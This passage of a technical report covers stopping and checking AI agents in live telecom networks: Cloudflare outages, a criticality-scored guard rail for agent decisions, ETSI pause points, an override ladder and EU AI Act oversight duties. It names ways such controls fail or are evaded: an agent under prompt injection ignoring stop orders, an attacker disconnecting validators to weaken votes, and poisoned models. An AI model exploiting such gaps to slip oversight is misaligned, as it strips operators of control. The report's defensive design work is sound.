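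However, if attackers learn that a broken detector lets everything through, they have a reason to break it. Failing open is also wrong where the check is the only barrier. Cloudflare's staff-login product, Access, failed closed in November, so nobody who failed to log in reached the application behind it. This no doubt annoyed customers, but failing open would have let anyone in.

Cloudflare has since adopted a third option, "fail stale", in which the system continues with the last good version. A bot detector working from an hour-old file will miss some new bots but still catch the rest. The company has to choose between failing open and failing closed only if no earlier version is available, and it now makes that choice separately for each product.

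A telecom operator would also have to choose how each function should fail. If the signature check on a new model breaks, the server should refuse the new model and keep the old one. Failing stale works less well for energy saving, because the previous day's loads are a poor guide to demand on the night of a concert, so the earlier rule of waking the cells still applies.

### Testing an off switch in every state

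After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to add more global kill switches, among other measures, but its next outage came from using one. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), from the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, still strongly supports such switches because engineers need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. It also points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and with it new ways to fail.

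An off switch is software, and it may fail in situations where nobody has used it before. An operator could test the switch for the energy-saving function under every combination of three conditions. The booster cell may be carrying traffic, handing its phones to neighbouring cells, sleeping, probing or waking up; the link to the management system may be working or broken; and the function may run centrally or in the base station. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 cases, few enough to test them all after every software update.

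Each test also has to check what happens after the switch is used. In December the switch disabled the rule as intended, but a later step that relied on the rule's result caused the damage. A test of the energy-saving switch should therefore confirm that the function stops sending commands, that the cell ends up awake and that customers can use it. Trouble is most likely when the switch is used while a cell is handing over its phones.

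An off switch that is rolled out in stages and takes 15 minutes to reach every server is of little use against a spreading fault. The December change was not urgent, though, because the testing tool was doing no harm, so the engineers could have turned it off on a few servers first. An operator can keep the instant route for emergencies and require stages for everything else. Choosing a switch to use against a misbehaving AI agent is a separate decision.

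### What Cloudflare promised and what it finished

Both outages happened because Cloudflare sent an untested configuration change to its whole network within seconds. The company had planned to fix this after the November outage but had not finished when the second one happened. Two outages in 17 days do not prove that a company has become less reliable, because, as Surfing Complexity shows, random incidents nearly always cluster. With 12 independent incidents a year, for example, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 1 in 19,000.

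On 19 December, Cloudflare gave the repairs priority over all other work and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. Before that deadline, the repair programme itself caused an outage. Cloudflare lets some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses, and engineers had automated the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes that the automation was meant to replace a potentially dangerous manual task.

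According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the new program requested a list of blocks awaiting deletion but gave no value for the setting that selects them. The server returned every block, and the program started deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100, or 25% of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that average rate, all 4,306 would have been withdrawn in a little over three hours.

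Stopping the program did not bring the addresses back. Full recovery took over four more hours, partly because the planned system for restoring a saved configuration was not yet in service. Tuber and Trumic promised a circuit breaker to halt changes that are too fast or too broad. The rate limit on sleep commands in the earlier gateway design serves a similar purpose.

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had completed the programme, about a month after the deadline.

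| Promise | What Cloudflare reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Release configuration changes in stages | A new system, Snapstone, adds stages, monitoring and automatic rollback; "in most cases" changes no longer go out instantly |
| Stop bad files from blocking traffic | Systems use the last good version where possible, then fail open or closed depending on the product |
| Give staff access during an outage | 18 key services have backup login routes, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April |
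| Add more global kill switches | Not mentioned, although Snapstone can stage changes to control settings like the one used in December |

The backup login routes address a problem similar to the one Rogers' engineers faced. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both outages these products kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools.

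In its announcement, Cloudflare gives its own assessment that the finished work would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, since either staging or the last-good-version rule would have contained the bad feature file.

To keep old mistakes from returning, Cloudflare has also written engineering rules and uses AI to check code against them. One rule bans the command that crashed the proxy in November, except in tests and build scripts. *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* (Reimann) reports that the AI reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations in about four months and withheld approval in almost 16,000 cases, or 7%. The rest were recommendations, because a rule blocks code only after the company has moved it from "approved" to "enforced". InfoQ (2026) considers this sensible, since blocking code for every violation would slow engineers down.

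Reimann does not say how many violations the reviewer missed. The reviewer should easily catch a banned command, but the query behind the bad feature file would be harder, because it had worked correctly until somebody changed the permissions on a different system.

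## Checking and stopping an AI agent's decisions in a live network

The kill switch that failed at Cloudflare in December 2025 disabled one fixed rule. An AI agent, software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, keeps making new decisions, so one bad change may follow another within seconds. An operator needs to check each decision before it reaches the network, and needs ways to stop the agent when bad decisions pass the check.

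### Holding a decision before it takes effect

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a guard rail that checks each decision separately. Sharma works for the equipment maker Ericsson. The guard rail is a design, with no prototype yet.

Normally a model analyses network data and produces an output, such as an instruction to reduce a cell's transmit power by 3 decibels. A management function then turns the output into a configuration change, a policy or a control message, and the network carries it out. Guard Rail Validation (GRV) holds the output before it reaches the management function. According to Sharma, the existing 3GPP standard for managing AI only lets an operator switch a model's whole inference function on or off, so stopping a bad decision also blocks the good ones.

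The management system can capture outputs automatically, without any change to the agent, or the agent can submit its own outputs for validation. Only automatic capture protects against a faulty or malicious agent, because such an agent could skip the submission. The agent must also have no other route to the equipment, and the gateway in the earlier design for the energy-saving controller ensures this. *Execution-Finality for AI-Native 5G/6G and O-RAN* (Das, 2026) proposes a similar separation, in which a change has no effect until a protected system has validated it. The document is one inventor's internet draft and is not a standard.

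Sharma's main example is an energy-saving rApp that finds a cell with no traffic and proposes turning it off. The measurement is accurate and the model is the approved one, but the cell is the only one in its area that serves a network slice for emergency services. Signatures and cross-checks on the load reading would not prevent this mistake.

### Scoring how critical a decision is

GRV scores each decision on six dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The table uses the default weights to compare the action on Sharma's emergency cell with the same action on an ordinary broadband cell.

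| Dimension | Range of scores | Weight | Emergency cell | Broadband cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Service affected | 1 (sensors and machines) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent's autonomy | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
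| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (contradictory changes, or many agents at once) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Maximum 21 | | 13 | 10 |

A total of 5 or more is medium, 9 or more is high and 13 or more is critical. The emergency cell only just reaches critical. If the operator had labelled the agent "supervised" instead of "autonomous", or classed turning the cell back on as immediate, the total would be 12 and the decision would get a weaker check. In a network that doesn't use slices, GRV treats every cell as ordinary broadband, so the only cell carrying emergency calls in a valley would score 10.

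GRV ignores the agent's own description of an action and looks up the action's type in the network's data model, so a malicious agent cannot disguise a shutdown as a read. But it treats an unknown target as a simple configuration change, which scores only 1 for type. Agents built on large language models sometimes refer to equipment that does not exist. *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)* (Vijay and Ethiraj, 2025), which proposes another framework for enforcing policy on such agents, calls this "hallucinated topology". GRV would be safer if it rejected any target missing from the inventory.

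The pattern score has a more serious gap, because GRV counts only repeated changes by the same agent to the same setting on the same target. An agent that put 200 different cells to sleep one after another would get a normal pattern score every time, even as a district lost its capacity. The operator needs a separate limit on how many cells can be asleep at once.

### Which check follows and when a person decides

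| Level | Check | If the check is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None; GRV logs the action | Not applicable |
| Medium | Comparison with limits set by the operator | A setting with no limit passes |
| High | One independent validator | Silence counts as "uncertain"; without a suitable validator, GRV only compares the action with the limits |
| Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three for an emergency slice | Too few answers reduce the check to one validator; with no answers, GRV blocks the action and alerts a person |

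The limits can cover a setting's value, how quickly it changes and hard constraints such as the minimum number of cells in an area. Sharma's examples include transmit power between 0 and 46 dBm and no more than five changes a minute to handover policy. A validator can be another model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain", and must include a reason with "disagree".

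For the emergency cell, a rule-based validator approves the shutdown because the load is zero. A second validator rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage, and a third rejects it because the change would breach the minimum coverage promised to the customer. GRV blocks the action, notifies the operator and logs the scores and votes. With a total score of 12, only one validator would have voted. If that had been the first one, which checks only load, the shutdown would have gone ahead.

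Voting can reduce errors considerably, but stricter voting rules block more harmless actions. Suppose each validator wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If GRV requires two of three validators to approve an action, it lets through 2.8% of harmful actions and blocks 2.8% of harmless ones. If it requires all three, it lets through only 0.1% of harmful actions but blocks 27.1% of harmless ones. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because validators that read the same false load from the same database would tend to be wrong together.

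The rules for incomplete checks are the weakest part of the design. Unanimity needs three answers. Read literally, the rules would therefore reduce the check on an emergency cell from three votes to one if a single validator did not respond. An attacker could cause this by disconnecting a validator, without having to corrupt it. Sharma also gives incompatible rules for a shortage of validators. In one passage, high-level decisions fall back to the operator's limits, and in another they must go to a person. An operator would do better to count every missing vote as an objection and every missing limit as a failure.

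In GRV, a critical action goes ahead without a person's approval if enough validators agree. GRV alerts a person when no validator answers. For uncertain cases, the operator can choose to delay the action, reduce its scope or send it to a person. The operator can also choose to send conflicts between agents to a person. An operator that wants a person to approve certain actions every time has to add a rule for that.

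When two agents propose conflicting changes, GRV gives priority first to the more critical service, then to urgent actions such as fault recovery, and then to the agent with the better reliability record. The operator's rules for particular applications come fourth. An agent's reliability record could therefore override an operator's rule that coverage always outranks energy saving.

The faster RIC has no time to consult validators, so its version of GRV compares each action with locally stored limits. It sends any action that is outside those limits or not on an approved list to the slower RIC. It looks for suspicious patterns only after actions have taken effect. An xApp's harmful action can therefore take effect without review by validators if it is within the limits and on the approved list.

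### A design without measurements

All the numbers in GRV are design choices. The evaluation consists of two tables, one matching six kinds of attack to parts of the framework and the other matching GRV's features to articles of the EU AI Act. Sharma acknowledges that there is "no empirical evaluation", so there are no figures for the delay GRV adds, the share of bad decisions it catches or the share of good ones it blocks.

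Some of the matches are also overstated. According to the attack table, pattern detection defends against poisoned models, but a poisoned model that makes a single harmful decision produces no pattern. The legal table lists the ability to halt the system, but none of GRV's four procedures describes how a person would do so.

Sharma recommends running GRV in a logging-only mode before letting it block anything. In this mode, an operator could cheaply get the missing figures for its own network. It could replay past changes that caused outages, along with several thousand that did not, and count how many in each group GRV would have blocked.

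### ETSI's controls for pausing and limiting a loop

GRV checks individual decisions. An operator can stop a whole loop with the governance controls in ETSI's ZSM 009 series, which are older and more developed than GRV. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021) says it is important that people can still interact with an autonomous system, including by approving or rejecting its actions.

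The most useful control is the pause point, a place in the control loop where execution can halt. Pause points are usually chosen at the design stage. When the loop reaches an active pause point, the output of that stage goes no further. Whoever activated the pause point is notified and can let the loop continue or stop it. They can also set a time limit and choose whether the loop continues or stops when it expires. For an energy-saving loop, stopping is the safer choice, because otherwise a sleep command would go ahead if the engineer was too busy to respond in time.

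In ETSI's sample implementation, the messaging layer between the stages holds the output, so a pause does not depend on the model that made the decision. ETSI recommends this layer but does not require it, and the stages may also communicate directly. An operator that wants to pause decisions reliably should require the layer, at least before the execution stage.

Support for pausing a loop on request is optional, and a pause takes effect only when the loop reaches its next pause point. If the only pause point comes before the analysis stage, a decision that has already passed it will still take effect. Every loop that ETSI's operation phase covers must support deactivation. Termination is a poor emergency stop because it is irreversible and removes the loop from the framework.

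ETSI also lets an authorised user disable a single action while the rest of the loop keeps running, or allow that action only under a condition, such as network usage above 80%. In an energy-saving loop, the user could disable "sleep" and leave "wake" available. This would often be better than pausing the loop, because a paused loop cannot wake the cells it has already put to sleep.

ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 2* (2022) gives procedures for using these controls. In one, an operator places a pause point before execution, reviews each proposed action and removes the pause point once they trust the loop. The operator's trust is based on the model they observed, so it makes sense to restore the pause point whenever the model changes. In another, a trigger automatically pauses or deactivates the loop. The trigger can be a performance value,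 an event, a time of day or a change in another loop.

Standards for setting the degree of human oversight are much less developed. ETSI's data model has an optional field for policies on autonomy and supervision, but doesn't define their format. ETSI (2023) set out to study how to set and evaluate levels of oversight, but none of its solutions does so. ITU's *Gap analysis for AN* lists the level and mechanisms of supervision among the gaps in standards for autonomous networks. An operator therefore has to define its own levels, for example by deciding which actions need approval, which need only a notification and which need neither.

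The 2021 specification also excludes loops that run entirely inside network equipment. This exclusion covers the distributed version of energy saving, in which the base station makes the decisions. 3GPP's *CCL* (2025) lists some similar controls among the Release 17 features for loops that maintain the quality of communication services: limits on a loop's actions, automatic changes of state and supervision of execution.

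### Telefónica's warning and what people still approve

Telefónica has warned that autonomous networks will need a kill switch so people can control AI that misbehaves, according to TelcoTitans' *Telefónica warns autonomous networks will need kill switch*. The warning carries some weight because Telefónica is one of the operators moving fastest towards Level 4.

*What is the contingency and continuity plan for an out-of-control AI?*, a post by de la Lastra on Telefónica's blog, recommends an off switch that authorised staff can reach and use easily, together with anomaly detection, isolated test environments and a plan for keeping the organisation running. The post cites an unnamed study that puts the chance of an AI becoming uncontrollable at about 5%, and the post compares this with the daily chance of a devastating tsunami. The comparison is not meaningful, because the 5% is not a daily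 figure. Ordinary errors would justify an off switch even if the chance of an AI becoming uncontrollable were zero.

De la Lastra also suggests a second AI that would monitor the first and could counteract harmful actions. It would resemble one of Sharma's validators, but it could act, so it would need an off switch too.

Operators say less about which decisions they keep for people. According to Operator Watch, Telefónica describes its Level 4 systems as acting on a goal that a person sets. One of them handles IP interfaces that repeatedly fail and recover. It looks for the cause and applies a fix without anyone's approval. If the fix fails, the system can block the port and send the job to field staff. Telefónica says this has reduced the effect of such faults on services by 70%.

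Vangjeli (2025) reports in *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* that Telefónica's security experts presented 15 risks of AI agents at a workshop of 24 organisations in Madrid and recommended human validation as one of several defences. Diego Lopez of Telefónica also expects people to keep a role in decision-making, according to TelecomTV's *Fully automated networks with no human touch are (still) sci-fi*. Neither account lists the changes that require approval. Customers and regulators would learn more about human control from such a list than from an autonomy score.

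### A ladder of overrides

An operator that can only shut an agent off completely must either tolerate its misbehaviour or lose everything useful it does. The ladder below offers less drastic steps. It is a proposal, not part of any standard, and combines ETSI's controls, Sharma's guard rail and the gateway from the earlier design.

| Override | Trigger | Who may use it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
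| Hold one action | A validator objects, or data are missing | The guard rail, or any control-room engineer | The agent and its other actions |
| Limit the rate | The agent makes more changes than usual, with no visible harm | The gateway, or any control-room engineer; raising the limit again takes two people | The agent, more slowly |
| Pause the loop | Service gets worse after the agent's changes, or the guard rail holds several actions in a row | An automatic trigger or one engineer; restarting takes two people | Monitoring, analysis and other loops; earlier changes stay in place |
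| Restore the last good configuration | Harm continues after the pause | The shift leader, or software for a restoration that staff have tested | The network on its earlier settings, with the agent paused |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | There are signs of an intruder, or the agent sends commands while paused | Security staff or the shift leader | The agent's program, without access; other agents |
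| Cut the agent's command path | Commands still arrive, or nobody can tell which agent sent them | One authorised engineer, at any hour | The network as configured, loops inside the equipment and the engineers' own access |

Engineers can take the ladder's steps out of order. If they suspect an intruder, they should go straight to the last two, because a pause leaves the intruder's access in place.

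Every step has to work even if the agent ignores it. The gateway holds actions, counts them and enforces a pause by refusing to pass on commands. Engineers restore settings through their own accounts, the login system refuses the revoked credentials, and a firewall or a disconnected port cuts the agent's connection. An instruction telling the agent to stop when asked is not an override. Telefónica's experts listed prompt injection among the risks. In this attack, someone hides text in the data an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. An agent manipulated this way might also disregard an engineer's instruction to stop.

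Revoking credentials can stop a single agent only if that agent has its own. If five agents share an account, revoking it stops all five, and the operator cannot tell from the logs which one caused the trouble. According to Fierce Network's *NGMN*, NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, considers agent identity critical in systems with several agents and wants each agent to have only the access it needs and a traceable history. The gateway should also end open sessions and check for revocation before each command, since an access token may otherwise work until it expires.

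Engineers must keep their own access to the network when the agent's command path is cut, or they cannot repair what the agent did. The Rogers outage showed why this access should not depend on the operational network.

### Safe states and the way back to them

Stopping an agent prevents new changes but does not undo those it has already made, and a badly timed stop can leave the network worse off than letting the agent finish. This is easy to solve for energy saving, because waking every cell is safe at any time, but other control loops need more preparation.

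Suppose an agent is upgrading the software on 12 servers in the 5G core, one at a time, and an engineer stops it during the seventh. If the stop takes effect immediately, the seventh server may be left with parts of both versions and unable to run either. The operator can instead place pause points between servers, so that the agent stops with six or seven servers on the new version and the rest on the old one. This is safe only if the two versions can work together, which staff have to test before the upgrade begins. If an intruder controls the agent, engineers may still have to stop it partway through a server's upgrade and rebuild that server by hand.

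When a loop moves traffic around a broken fibre, the old routes no longer work, so the safe state may be to keep the current routes until an engineer has planned better ones. Telefónica's system also moves to a simpler state when it blocks a faulty port, but that is safe only if the remaining links can carry the traffic. According to Operator Watch, O2 Germany simulates the failure of individual links on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. An operator could use such a simulation to check a safe state before relying on it.

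The last good configuration is the last one saved before the agent's first suspect change. If an agent made a bad change at 3 a.m. and customers noticed the effects at 8 a.m., a copy saved at 7 a.m. would already contain the mistake. Restoring the whole earlier copy would also erase good changes that other people and systems have made since then. It is better to reverse only the agent's own changes, which requires a log of each setting's old and new values.

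Returning a network to its safe state all at once can overload it, so engineers may need to restore areas in stages. They also need to test the whole sequence in advance, including the off switch. Cloudflare's off switch caused an outage when staff applied it to a type of rule they had never used it on before.

An ETSI report recommends that standards specify a fallback mechanism for control loops that use machine learning, to be used in abnormal conditions such as situations the loop has rarely handled. The report does not specify a mechanism, so each operator has to design its own.

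### How many cells a faulty agent can reach

An illustrative calculation shows why the speed of a stop and the rate of change both matter. If every change affects new cells, then:

cells affected = changes per minute × cells per change × minutes until the agent stops

Suppose an agent makes four changes a minute, each affecting ten new cells, and staff take nine minutes to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. By then, the agent has affected 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 cells. If the gateway allows only one change a minute and an automatic stop halts the agent within two minutes, it affects at most 1 × 10 × 2 = 20 cells.

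| Changes per minute | Minutes until the stop | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 360 |
| 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 |

Automatic detection and a rate limit each remove at least three-quarters of the damage when used alone. An operator that doesn't trust its automatic detection can therefore get much of the benefit from a rate limit, which works even when bad decisions aren't detected.

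Stopping the agent sooner also shortens the time each cell is affected. If the agent works at a steady pace, the average cell has been affected for half the period before the stop. The total is then 360 × 4.5 = 1,620 cell-minutes in the slow case, 81 times the 20 × 1 = 20 cell-minutes in the fast one. The difference grows during the repair, because at 40 cells a minute engineers need nine more minutes to restore 360 cells but only half a minute to restore 20.

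The calculation holds only if a person or an automatic check notices the problem within minutes. If an agent wrongly puts ten cells to sleep every minute from three in the morning and the congestion appears only at eight, it will have put 3,000 cells to sleep despite the rate limit. A cap of 100 cells asleep at once without approval would limit the damage however long detection takes. The automatic stop should also respond to the agent's actions, such as the number of cells asleep, because complaints and congestion may come hours later.

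A low limit on how many changes an agent can make per minute can also do harm by slowing repairs. If each change covers ten cells, an agent repairing a real fault in 360 cells would need 36 minutes at one change a minute, but nine minutes at four. Operators can set different limits for different actions and exempt commands that return cells to their safe state.

### What supervision can and cannot do

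Human approval can become meaningless when an agent works too quickly. An agent that makes four changes a minute makes 1,920 in an eight-hour shift, so an engineer approving each one would have 15 seconds per decision, with no breaks. After a few hundred harmless changes, most people would probably start approving them without looking.

This is a good argument against asking people to approve every change, but approval may still be useful for some of them. If a guard rail sent 1% of changes to an engineer, they would have about 19 to review in a shift, or one every 25 minutes. They would also need to see why each change was referred to them, including any validator's objection and the services at risk. To test whether engineers are reviewing changes carefully, the operator can occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be harmful, with the gateway set to block it, and count how many of these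 the engineers approve.

People also react too slowly to some faults. In the earlier example, most of the 360 cells were lost while staff were working out what was happening. The first stop therefore has to be automatic, with a person deciding afterwards whether to restart the agent. A mistaken stop is easy to accept for energy saving, where the network just uses some extra electricity, but much harder to accept for a loop that is repairing an outage.

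Automation can also erode the skills staff need to override it. Lopez expects it to shrink operations teams and require many of the staff to learn new skills, according to TelecomTV. Telefónica's technology chief, Andrea Folgueiras, also treats reskilling as part of the move to automation, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*. Training staff for new work will not by itself preserve their ability to run the network by hand. An operator can maintain that ability by switching a loop off in one district for a shift every few months and having staff run the district manually.

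Such drills would maintain engineers' skills, but a few engineers still could not make 1,920 changes in a shift. The safe state therefore has to require far fewer decisions than normal automated operation, even if the network runs less efficiently. An operator that cannot find such a state for a task has a strong reason not to hand that task fully to an agent.

### When other loops, or an attacker, respond to the stop

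Stopping one control loop changes the conditions for others. If engineers stop the energy-saving loop and wake the booster cells, a traffic-steering loop will move phones onto those cells, and a third loop may adjust transmit power to reduce interference. Each reaction may be reasonable on its own, but together they can make the network unstable just when engineers are trying to understand it.

According to ETSI, pausing a loop should in most cases also pause the loops below it, but a subordinate loop with independent goals can continue. ETSI proposes that the pause message include an instruction on whether subordinate loops should pause. The message may not reach every loop, though. In another ETSI design, a local loop at a remote site keeps working when it loses contact with the central one. This keeps the site in service during an ordinary fault, but it also means that cutting off the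 central loop doesn't stop the local one. A permission that expires unless renewed, as described earlier for base stations, would stop it.

A worse problem can arise if the management system treats a deliberate stop as a fault. ETSI's 2022 specification describes a procedure in which one management domain shuts down for maintenance and another takes over its work. The second domain may also receive the first one's models to help it learn faster. If engineers had shut down the first domain because its model was making bad decisions, the takeover could put the same model back in control in the second domain. Each stop command should therefore include a reason, and a loop or model that engineers stopped for misbehaviour should stay out of service until a person releases it.

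Before relying on an override, an operator can map which control loops react to which others, then test the override in a simulation and in one small area of the network. In an emergency, engineers could also freeze closely linked loops for a few minutes, except those repairing faults.

An attacker could also use the override, either by forging pause and resume messages or by restoring old settings that bring back a weakness engineers had removed. Even without access to the controls, an attacker might trigger an automatic pause by flooding a cell with traffic until its performance drops.

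Despite these risks, the operator should keep the override and protect it, because without one it has no good way to respond to a compromised agent. The permissions in the ladder help by making it easy to stop an agent and hard to restart it. An intruder with one stolen account could then halt energy saving, which wastes electricity, but could not restart a loop that engineers had stopped. The operator should control the restoration of old settings more tightly than pausing, because restoration changes the network. It should allow only configurations it has tested and signed, and alert a second person whenever anyone restores one.

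Some loops, such as those that reroute emergency calls, are dangerous to stop, and making them easy to stop gives an attacker too much power. An automatic trigger for such a loop should require evidence from two independent sources, and should first limit the loop's actions instead of pausing it. One engineer should still be able to stop the loop by hand, but doing so should immediately alert colleagues who can check that the order was genuine.

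## Human oversight and cybersecurity duties under the EU AI Act

The standards described so far let operators choose whether to give people a way to stop the automation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires one, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most AI that runs telecom networks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest and rewrote the definition that determines which network AI is high-risk.

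### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks.

Since 27 July 2026, a component meets the definition of a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimising performance or automating work. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* makes the same point about the consequences of a malfunction.

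Recital 55, which explains the law's aims but is not a binding rule, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but are "not necessary" for the infrastructure to work, as quoted in DATUREX's *Recital 55*. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because the servers can run without it. The recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

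The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the test further by requiring a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against events that would injure people or damage property. The Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

Under the draft, the system is high-risk only if the operator using it is a "critical entity", a company its government has formally identified as critical under a separate EU directive. One criterion is whether an incident at the company would cause significant disruption. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a national operator but not at a small regional one. The operator does not have to reveal its status, so the supplier may not know which case applies. However, the operator can require compliance in the contract.

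None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May, before lawmakers adopted the new definition. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, it was still a draft in September, with no timetable for adoption.

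### The energy-saving loop

The Commission's examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that optimise a network or predict its load. The energy-saving loop does both to save electricity, so its purpose does not make it high-risk.

The loop might still qualify as high-risk because of the consequences of its failure. If the shutdown in Sharma's example went ahead and the emergency services lost their only cell, somebody could die because help came too late, and a court might decide that Article 6(1b) covers this kind of danger. The draft guidelines suggest otherwise, because for critical infrastructure they recognise only six safety functions, all involving deliberate protection, and do not count dangerous failure alone. But guidelines cannot override the Act. The loop is probably not high-risk when it controls ordinary booster cells, because the coverage cell underneath can still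 carry emergency calls, but its status is uncertain when it controls a cell with no such backup.

The test could also give an operator more legal duties for adding a safeguard than for leaving it out. Suppose an operator adds an AI validator to stop the loop from removing emergency coverage. The validator is meant to prevent a risk to people's safety, so it fits the definition better than the loop it checks. A fixed rule, such as a ban on turning off listed cells, would avoid the extra duties because the Act does not generally treat rules written entirely by people as AI.

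### A model that routes emergency calls

Annex III, point 5(d), covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. A model that ranks waiting calls by urgency is high-risk under this point, even if a person decides which call to answer. The European Commission excludes AI that only carries emergency calls across a network. It accepts that such a system may affect the availability of the service, but does not consider it inherently responsible for harm.

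A model that finds a path around a broken link is therefore probably outside point 5(d). A model that uses the caller's location to choose an emergency centre is probably outside it too, because it does not assess the call itself. But this second model might be a safety component under point 2. The Commission excludes a "mere conduit" from that point, meaning a system that passes traffic along without controlling its content or destination, but this model chooses the destination.

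One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a traffic control system whose failure could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. This strengthens the case that a model that chooses the emergency centre for a call is also high-risk. A lost emergency call can delay an ambulance at least as much, so it seems to pose a direct risk too. Until the Commission or a court resolves this, an operator would be wise to treat such a model as high-risk.

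### An intrusion detector and AI inside radio equipment

The intrusion detector is the easiest of the three to classify. If the operator uses it solely for cybersecurity, recital 55 excludes it. Blocking attacks automatically does not seem to change this, because the Commission's examples of excluded systems include a decoy that neutralises threats in real time.

The word "solely" limits the exclusion, however. If the same software also detected overheating batteries and shut them down, it would have a safety function. A smaller doubt is that the exclusion is in a recital, not an article, so someone could argue that a detector whose false alarms might cut off emergency calls is a safety component under Article 6(1b).

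The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warns that several examples in the European Commission's draft guidance could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The electricity examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this criticism. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Yet elsewhere the guidelines state that human involvement does not change a system's class.

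AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment. Base stations are radio equipment, which EU product law regulates. The omnibus narrowed this route by disregarding assessments that concern only risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Few models in base stations are likely to be high-risk on this basis.

### What Article 14 requires

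Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and guard against trusting it too readily. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that they be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

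If the energy-saving loop were high-risk, an engineer would have to be able to reject a proposed sleep command, wake a cell that the loop had put to sleep, and stop the loop. ETSI's security requirements for closed loops include none of these abilities. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so the loop could still run at full speed.

Article 14 does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether a loop that halted and left 300 booster cells asleep would comply. The sensible reading extends the safe state to the network, since a stop that protects only the software would do little for anybody's safety. The article also sets no time limit for the stop and does not require it to work when the operational network is down, the condition that defeated Rogers' engineers. Technical standards could supply these details, but they are late, and lawmakers gave the delay as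 one reason for postponing the duties.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, a high-risk system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to three attacks that matter here:

- Data poisoning, the manipulation of training data.
- Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-trained component that the supplier builds on.
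- Misleading inputs, such as the false load readings that Gajjar and colleagues tested.

The system must also withstand errors and faults, so it must handle a stuck load counter as well as a forged reading. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this.

Suppliers of models that keep learning in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. An energy-saving model could easily develop this problem. A booster cell records no traffic while the model has it in sleep mode, so a model trained on those records might predict no demand there. The supplier could prevent this by marking sleeping hours as missing data instead of zero demand.

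Like ETSI's requirements, Article 15 sets no minimum performance levels, such as how large a false reading the model must withstand or what share of attacks it must detect. The omnibus also links the article to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. Accuracy and robustness still need separate evidence.

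### Who is responsible when an operator adapts a model

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses the system. Usually the supplier is the provider and the telecom operator is the deployer.

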